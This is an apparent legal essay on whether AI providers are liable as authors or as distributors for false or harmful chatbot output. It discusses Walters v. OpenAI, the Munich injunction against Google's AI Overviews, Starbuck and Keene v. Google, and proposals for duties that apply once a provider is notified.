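Without Section 230 immunity, a plaintiff can sue a provider under ordinary law, but the provider isn't automatically liable. Whether it is treated as a bookseller or an author then starts to matter. Even an author is not strictly liable for libel on matters of public concern, because *Gertz* requires some fault. Public figures must prove actual malice whoever the defendant is, so the distinction makes little difference to them.

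Whether an AI provider is treated as an author or a bookseller matters most to a private person whose reputation suffers before anyone has complained. That person can argue that an author wrote carelessly, or that a developer released a system without checking how often it generates false accusations of crime. The same argument usually fails against a distributor such as a bookseller, who has no general duty to check the material for defamation.

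Outside libel, the difference can be larger. Baran and her co-authors point out that a company can be liable for false advertising under the federal Lanham Act without intending to deceive anyone. A company that helps with another's false advertising is liable only if it knows about it, but the "creator" of the advertisement might be liable without that knowledge.

### *Walters v. OpenAI*

On May 19, 2025, OpenAI won the first American libel case to test these ideas. Frederick Riehl, a journalist, had asked ChatGPT to summarize a lawsuit brought by the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. When he pasted in parts of the complaint, the summary was accurate. When he gave it a link, ChatGPT first responded that it couldn't open the document. After he tried repeatedly, it produced a summary with the false claim that the suit accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling from the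 foundation. Riehl worked out within about an hour and a half that this was untrue.

Judge Tracie Cason of the Gwinnett County Superior Court in Georgia ruled for OpenAI without a trial. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025) sets out her three grounds:

- The output had no defamatory meaning. A reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken it as fact, given ChatGPT's warnings and his own knowledge of the lawsuit, and Riehl didn't believe it.
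- Walters had not shown fault. He offered no evidence of what a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have done, and he didn't rebut an expert who testified that OpenAI led the industry in reducing errors. He was also a public figure and could not show actual malice.
- Walters had no damages to recover. He admitted that the output hadn't harmed him, and he had never asked for a correction or retraction, which Georgia law requires before a plaintiff can win punitive damages.

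Walters had argued that OpenAI was negligent to release ChatGPT at all, because it knew the model made things up. Cason replied that this would amount to strict liability, because a developer could not offer such a model "no matter the care it took". Her worry is close to Brennan's in *Smith*. But she held OpenAI to the standard of a reasonable publisher rather than a distributor, so OpenAI won without needing the bookseller's protection.

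The ruling is a weaker guide to future cases than the result suggests, mainly because Walters brought so little evidence. Eric Goldman notes in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* that a company as dominant as OpenAI more or less sets the industry standard that courts then use to judge it. Musser, Wang and Karr had offered the court a better method. They proposed using product liability law to judge design choices before release, and agency law, which covers people who act on another's behalf, to judge a company's oversight afterwards. Under this method, a plaintiff might show that OpenAI had skipped a cheap and effective safeguard.

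Cason's first ground also depends on the reader having been unusually skeptical. Musser and his co-authors had argued that a disclaimer should be weighed against OpenAI's marketing of ChatGPT as reliable. OpenAI would have a much harder case to defend if an employer asked ChatGPT about a job applicant, believed the answer and hired someone else. Judge Adams has since let a libel suit over Google's AI tools proceed in *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026).

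### The Munich injunction

A German court took a different view of whose words an AI system produces. On January 20 and 26, 2026, people searched Google for a Munich publishing house's name and the German word for "scam," a combination that Google's autocomplete suggested. Google's AI Overview, the generated summary above the search results, linked the publisher to fraud and subscription traps.

The publisher and a subsidiary sent Google a lawyer's letter on February 2. Google replied that it couldn't handle complaints at the email address they had used and referred the companies to an online form, which they filled in. A search on February 10 produced a similar summary.

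Google argued that it was only a search engine displaying other people's information, and so was liable only once someone had shown it an obvious violation. In its judgment of May 28, 2026, Munich Regional Court I (2026) rejected this and treated the summaries as Google's "own content", for which Google was directly responsible. According to the trade publication PPC Land, the judges reasoned that:

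- the system had written a new, structured answer, including claims that none of the linked pages contained;
- only Google controlled the algorithms;
- people can use the internet without AI Overviews, whereas they need ordinary search;
- if Google were a mere intermediary, the publishers might have no one to hold responsible for claims that existed only in the summary.

The court took seriously the last reason, which is Lemley's problem again. The judges also gave little weight to the label saying that AI had written the summary, because casual readers don't check the links. Cason had given much more weight to OpenAI's warnings.

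The court issued a preliminary injunction that bars Google from repeating the listed claims, but awarded no damages. Each violation can bring a fine of up to €250,000 or, alternatively, detention of Google's managers. The court rejected a few of the publishers' requests and ordered Google to pay 80 percent of the costs.

German law allows an order like this without fault if there is an unlawful interference and a risk that it will happen again. Damages would have required intent or negligence. The ruling is therefore less severe than "liable as an author" sounds, since Google doesn't have to pay for a mistake it couldn't have known about. The case would have been a stronger test of the bookseller rule if the publishers had never complained. PPC Land reports that the court found the publishers had notified Google twice, so Google might have lost under a notice rule as well.

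Xpert.Digital quotes a statement, evidently from Google, that the company disagrees with the ruling and plans to appeal. No higher court appears to have ruled by early December 2026. In an earlier case, a Frankfurt court accepted in September 2025 that Google could in principle be liable for a false AI Overview, but it rejected the surgeons' complaint because it found the summary accurate when read as a whole.

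### When the harm isn't libel

A chatbot can also do harm without saying anything false about anyone, such as by giving dangerous medical advice or encouraging a suicide. Plaintiffs in these cases often turn to product liability, under which the maker of a defective product may have to pay for injuries even if it was careful. *Smith* allowed that kind of rule for a grocer's food but not for a bookseller's books, so whether it can apply to a chatbot depends largely on whether the chatbot is more like food or a book.

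In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people picked and ate wild mushrooms after consulting *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms*, and both needed liver transplants. They sued Putnam, the book's American publisher, which had neither written nor edited it. The Ninth Circuit ruled for Putnam. It held that a publisher has no duty to check a book's accuracy, and that product liability law doesn't cover the ideas and expression in a book, partly because liability without fault would discourage people from sharing ideas.

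The *Winter* court distinguished aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products. It compared a chart to a compass, a technical tool that people use without thinking about the ideas behind it, and suggested that software that fails to work as designed might be similar. Both sides of an AI case can use *Winter*. If someone photographs a mushroom and asks a chatbot whether it is safe to eat, the answer is text, like the encyclopedia, but the user is treating the chatbot as an instrument, like the compass. A developer also can't say, as Putnam could, that it had no part in the writing.

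A federal court in Florida faced the question in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025). Megan Garcia sued after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, killed himself in February 2024 following months of conversations with role-playing chatbots on Character.AI. On May 21, 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims proceed. She was not prepared at that stage to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. She also held that the app was a product for claims about defects in its design, such as the lack of age checks, but not for claims about the ideas expressed in the conversations. She let Garcia pursue Google too, as the alleged maker of a component, which suggests that a company supplying a model for someone else's app may also face liability.

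In January 2026 the defendants agreed to settle, so no appeals court reviewed the decision. Conway's doubt about speech is hard to reconcile with *Smith*, because the Court there was concerned with what the public could read as well as the bookseller's rights. She did, however, allow the company to rely on its users' right to receive speech. Her distinction between design and ideas is more promising. If a company is liable for having no age check, it will add one, and adults can mostly go on talking as before. But a company will block the subject of suicide if it is liable whenever a conversation about it ends badly, even for people the conversation might have helped.

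A lawyer can describe almost any harmful sentence as a design defect, namely the system's tendency to produce such sentences. The plaintiffs in *Winter* argued similarly that Putnam should at least have printed a warning. The court answered that Putnam would have had to investigate the book to know what to warn about, and that it had no duty to investigate. That answer would help an AI developer less because, as Henderson and colleagues describe, researchers already spend many hours probing models for dangerous answers. A developer that tests its models this way may know about a danger well before any user complains.

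## What should an AI provider owe once it has been told of a false or harmful output?

Testing can show a developer that its model sometimes invents criminal records, but it will rarely reveal that the model has invented one for a particular dentist in Ohio. The dentist can tell the developer by complaining. The best-known proposal for what the developer should do next comes from Eugene Volokh, a law professor.

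### Volokh's proposal

In *Large Libel Models?* (2023), Volokh argues tentatively that a company may have actual malice if it is notified of specific false information its software has produced and refuses to act. He explains how this would work in *Knowing/Reckless Falsehood Theories in "Large Libel Models" Lawsuits Against AI Companies*, part of a draft he serialized on his blog, The Volokh Conspiracy. He uses the example of a man he calls R.R., whom a chatbot falsely linked to a federal crime, with made-up newspaper quotations as support.

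In Volokh's example, R.R. denies the story, pointing out that the quotations don't appear in the newspapers and that there is no record of any federal prosecution of him. An employee can check the quotations with a couple of searches. The employee then knows that the statement is false, or at least probably false, and if the company lets the program keep repeating it, the company is acting knowingly or recklessly.

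Being told of a specific false output is different from knowing that chatbots make mistakes. Reason's *The A.I. Defamation Cases Are Here* quotes Volokh's comparison with a newspaper, which doesn't have actual malice just because it knows that its writers sometimes get things wrong. Mark Walters apparently never told OpenAI about the embezzlement story before he sued, which is one reason Volokh doubted his case from the start.

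Volokh calls the remedy notice-and-blocking. Before the user sees an answer, a filter written by the company checks it against a table of assertions that the system must not make. An employee adds an assertion to the table whenever a notice proves sound, and nobody has to alter the model. Volokh asks the company to take reasonable steps fairly promptly, and he thinks those steps should be enough to avoid liability for knowing defamation. A private person could still sue over carelessness in the original design.

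Volokh also limits the duty. If a chatbot accurately reports an accusation from a credible source, and the accused person disputes the accusation, he is inclined not to make the company investigate who is right.

Volokh treats the bookseller's duty as a minimum, since AI companies build the programs that produce the falsehoods. But in *The Duty Not to Continue Distributing Your Own Libels*, Volokh (2021) found that courts hadn't settled whether an author who innocently posts a falsehood online must correct it after learning the truth. A provider that called itself an author might therefore argue that it owes less than a bookseller. I doubt that would work for a chatbot, because it composes the false sentence again for each new user.

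### Rival proposals

Spence Purnell of the R Street Institute, a think tank, offers a narrower version in the James Madison Institute's *AI, Free Speech, and Fitting LLMs Into Existing Law* (2025). He thinks Section 230 normally protects AI providers, which is a minority view, and he would remove that protection only if all of these conditions hold:

- the model invented the allegation;
- the user didn't ask for it or plant it;
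- the provider received a notice with the exact prompt and output and an explanation of why the claim is false;
- the victim suffered concrete harm;
- the provider failed to fix the problem within a reasonable time.

Purnell's rule has a serious weakness in requiring the exact prompt. If an employer asks a chatbot about a job applicant and then rejects her, the employer has the prompt and the applicant may never see it. The rule would also give her no remedy for a job she lost before she complained.

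*Inevitable Errors* (Lidsky and Daves, 2025) proposes two duties for AI producers that would apply before anyone complains. They would have to warn users about invented answers and keep search records for a limited time so that plaintiffs could prove harm. Producers that complied would count as distributors.

The records would help with a problem that John Goldberg raises in Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship. If a friend tells you that a chatbot is calling you a thief, you can notify the company, but you will struggle to prove damages because you don't know who else has seen the claim. Goldberg agrees with most of Volokh's analysis but thinks it is more reasonable to fear too little liability than too much. The drawback of keeping records is that the provider would have a file of who had been asking about whom.

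### The Take It Down Act

Congress already requires fast removal of one kind of harmful material. Under the Take It Down Act of 2025, a covered platform must remove an intimate image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown, if that person didn't consent to its publication. The platform must also make reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies. The Act covers AI-generated fakes as well as real photographs.

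The Federal Trade Commission enforces the removal duty against public websites and apps that mainly provide a forum for users' content, and against sites that regularly publish such images. A chatbot that answers one person in private doesn't fit that description well, so the duty falls mainly on the social network where someone posts a fake rather than on the developer whose model made it. The NO FAKES Act, a bill that senators reintroduced in April 2025, would create a comparable removal process for unauthorized digital copies of a person's voice or likeness.

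The 48-hour deadline would be harder to meet for libel. A moderator can usually see that an image is intimate, the person in it knows whether she consented, and software can match identical copies. But a moderator who reads that a contractor cheated his customers can't tell from the sentence whether it is true, and the next version will be worded differently.

### What a provider can do, and why it may not work

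The quickest response is to filter the model's output. A filter that looks for exact wording will miss "served time for theft" if the blocked phrase is "convicted of stealing". A second language model can do better by judging whether an answer makes the blocked claim in any wording, though it will still make some mistakes. The filter should also distinguish between people who share a name, so that blocking the false claim that one John Miller is a murderer doesn't block true reports about another John Miller who is.

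The simplest filter blocks a person's name. In late 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT broke off when it was about to write certain names. One was that of Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who had threatened to sue OpenAI because ChatGPT falsely said he had gone to prison for bribery. Blocking his name stopped the libel, but it also stopped ChatGPT from saying that Hood had helped expose the bribery.

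If the system looks up documents before it answers, the provider can exclude a bad source or add a better one. This helps only when the source caused the mistake. Retraining might reduce the error more generally, but it is slow and expensive, it can change other answers, and the claim could still return.

None of these fixes deals well with new falsehoods about the same person. A filter that stops a chatbot from calling someone a thief will still let it call him an arsonist. Dangerous advice raises a different problem, because blocking one sentence will leave the same advice available in other forms. If a user reports that a chatbot recommended a lethal combination of medicines, the provider should also test related questions.

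### Who should get the notice?

A person who gets a false answer from the chatbot on an airline's help page will probably complain to the airline, even if another company developed the model. The airline can filter the answers on its own page or switch the chatbot off. The developer can fix the model for all its customers but may never hear about the complaint.

A sensible rule would make the deployer responsible for its own service once notified, and require it to forward the complaint to the developer. The developer's duty would begin when it received the complaint, since one company's knowledge isn't automatically another's. For a downloadable model, the developer could warn known users, and anyone running an old copy would have to filter its output. Providers should also have to publish a working contact address, which would have spared the Munich publishers a second complaint.

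### *Starbuck v. Google*

The Delaware case *Starbuck v. Google* directly raises the question of notice. Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist and filmmaker, first complained publicly in December 2023 that Bard, an early Google chatbot, was spreading lies about him. A Google employee corresponded with him, then wrote in February 2024 that she had tried to help but failed, and that she had resigned.

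Google's legal department received further notices from Starbuck on July 31 and August 12, 2025. He is suing over 22 later outputs, dated from August 14 to October 17. According to his complaint, Google's AI tools produced statements that he had been accused of raping a minor, had a criminal record, and had shot a man in the leg. Google does not contend that the outputs were true.

On July 24, 2026, Judge Adams refused to dismiss the case. At this stage, Delaware courts ask only whether a plaintiff could possibly succeed, an easier test to meet than the federal one. The Hoover Institution (2026), introducing a discussion with Volokh about the case, calls the state's pleading rules "unusually permissive".

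The leniency was important because neither side had given the judge the two notices, so she didn't know which false statements they identified, if any. She held that the notices might have listed the same 22 claims and reached the people responsible for policing the outputs, and that those people might have done nothing even though they could have acted.

Starbuck will eventually have to prove actual malice by clear and convincing evidence, because the parties agreed for this motion that he is a public figure. He must also trace that malice to the people at Google responsible for the outputs. Google argued that letters to its lawyers didn't show what its engineers knew. Adams replied that Google had cited no binding case requiring Starbuck to notify the engineers directly, and that the legal department might be among those responsible.

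The judge also allowed Starbuck to rely on an alleged output from Google's AI stating that Google had deliberately engineered it to be biased against him. This shows how low the bar was, because that output could have been as false as the one about a shooting.

In the list of outputs, the claim that Starbuck took part in the January 6 riot appears four times between August 15 and August 27. If his notices had identified it, a filter might have stopped all four. But many of the other accusations differ from one another, and Google couldn't have put the shooting story in a table of known falsehoods unless an earlier version had already appeared. To win on those accusations, Starbuck may need to show that Google had a duty to stop its AI from inventing any crimes about him, which is broader than the duty Volokh proposes.

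The ruling leaves most of the difficult questions open. Google assumed for this motion that an AI output can be defamatory, and it didn't argue that Section 230 protected it. The judge didn't decide what effect Google's disclaimers had, whether Google could have fixed the problem, or whether the notices gave anyone knowledge.

### *Keene v. Google*

James Keene, a former FBI operative whose story inspired the television series *Black Bird*, has a similar claim in federal court in Illinois. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) reports that Judge Thomas Durkin let part of the case proceed in September 2026. Durkin treated Keene as a limited public figure, who must prove actual malice. He also found that the parties disputed whether a disclaimer had appeared with the answers.

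In his amended complaint of October 14, Keene alleges that Google's AI Overviews described him in May 2025 as serving a life sentence, and later as serving it for murdering three women. One answer cited Wikipedia, but he says the article contained no such claim. If he is right, correcting the article would not have fixed the answer.

Keene says he complained twice that May and again after June 27, and that Google privately apologized for an "unknown error" by its AI. He alleges that an Overview repeated the life-sentence claim in June 2026 and that another called him a "former drug-dealing kingpin" in September.

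If Keene can prove the apology, he may have better evidence than Starbuck, because it would suggest that someone at Google accepted that the original statements were false. He would still have to connect that person to the later outputs. The apology would help more with the repeated claim about a life sentence than with "kingpin", a new and vaguer claim that he also disputes.

### A complaint is not the same as knowledge

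Both cases depend on the difference between receiving a complaint and knowing that a statement is false. In *St. Amant v. Thompson* (1968), the U.S. Supreme Court held that recklessness requires evidence that the defendant had serious doubts about whether the statement was true, and that a failure to investigate isn't enough by itself.

Volokh relies on *Harte-Hanks v. Connaughton* (1989), in which nobody at a newspaper listened to tapes it had access to that might have disproved its story. The Court held that a jury could find actual malice in such deliberate avoidance of the truth. But the Court also recognized that people routinely deny accusations, and that a denial alone needn't alert a reporter to a likely error.

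Volokh goes a little too far when he suggests that a reporter who ignores a subject's denial is plainly reckless, because recklessness depends on what the subject provides. If R.R. shows that a quotation doesn't exist, an employee who checks will have serious doubts. If he writes only "this is a lie", the employee has learned only that he objects. That bare denial might still matter for a private plaintiff who needs to prove only negligence, because a careful company might have looked at the court records.

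### Why a provider might block the truth

In a hypothetical case, a building contractor who was convicted of fraud complains that a chatbot's statement about the conviction is false. The provider thinks that if it refuses to block the statement, there is a 5% chance it will have to pay a $100,000 award. Refusing therefore costs $5,000 on average, before legal fees. If all future answers about the conviction would together earn the provider $1, refusing makes financial sense only if the chance of losing is below 1 in 100,000. The provider therefore blocks the true statement, and the contractor's next customer doesn't learn about the conviction.

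Five percent is probably too high for a documented conviction, since truth is a defense to libel. But the result is the same if there is a 5% chance of a lawsuit that costs $100,000 to win. Volokh acknowledges the danger in The Volokh Conspiracy's *"Large Libel Models" Lawsuits, the Aggregate Costs of Liability*. He expects companies worried about juries to limit what their systems say about real people, even accurate information, and he thinks new companies would find the legal costs hardest to bear. However, a chatbot that refuses to discuss well-known facts will annoy its users, so the $1 may understate the cost of blocking at scale.

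Requiring sworn notices would discourage pranksters, but not people who are sincerely wrong or willing to lie. It could even make rejecting a notice riskier for the company, because a plaintiff's lawyer would ask why it ignored a sworn statement.

Penalties for false notices work only if someone enforces them. Copyright law lets victims of knowingly false takedown notices sue, and it lets the person who posted the material send a counter-notice. A chatbot's output has no such poster, so nobody has the same reason to object when the provider blocks it. A public list of blocked claims would help outsiders catch abuse, but it would also republish the libelous ones.

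A duty to investigate doesn't solve the problem on its own. In the contractor's case, suppose a $200 check reduces the chance of losing to 0.5%. Keeping the statement would then cost $700 on average, still far more than $1. Even if the check gave the provider complete immunity, blocking without checking would save $200. *Smith* left open whether a state could require a bookseller to investigate, but a duty that applies only when the provider wants to keep a statement would encourage it to block.

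Requiring evidence from the person complaining would work better. A provider could safely reject a notice that did not point to something an employee could quickly check, such as a missing quotation or a court record. It could then refuse the contractor at almost no risk and without a long investigation. But some honest people would be left without a remedy, because it is hard to document that something never happened.

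Narrow blocking also helps. The provider could allow the fraud claim only when the system finds and cites a reliable source, rather than suppressing the contractor's name. This would keep a real conviction available and usually block an invented one. The method is weaker when the system misreads its source, as Keene alleges Google's did.

### Does blocking a chatbot silence anyone?

The *Zeran* court feared that platforms would delete posts after complaints, which would silence the people who wrote them. Blocking a chatbot's sentence doesn't silence a human author, and any newspaper article or court record behind it stays online. If the model made up the claim, readers lose no true information. The case for liability after notice is therefore stronger for invented statements than for users' posts.

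The argument is much weaker for true statements. Brennan's concern in *Smith* was partly for readers, and The Volokh Conspiracy similarly argues that AI output deserves First Amendment protection because of what readers gain from it, even though the program has no self to express. A platform that deletes one post leaves other people free to repeat the claim there, but a provider that adds the contractor's conviction to its table withholds it from everyone who asks that chatbot, and most of them won't know that anything is missing.
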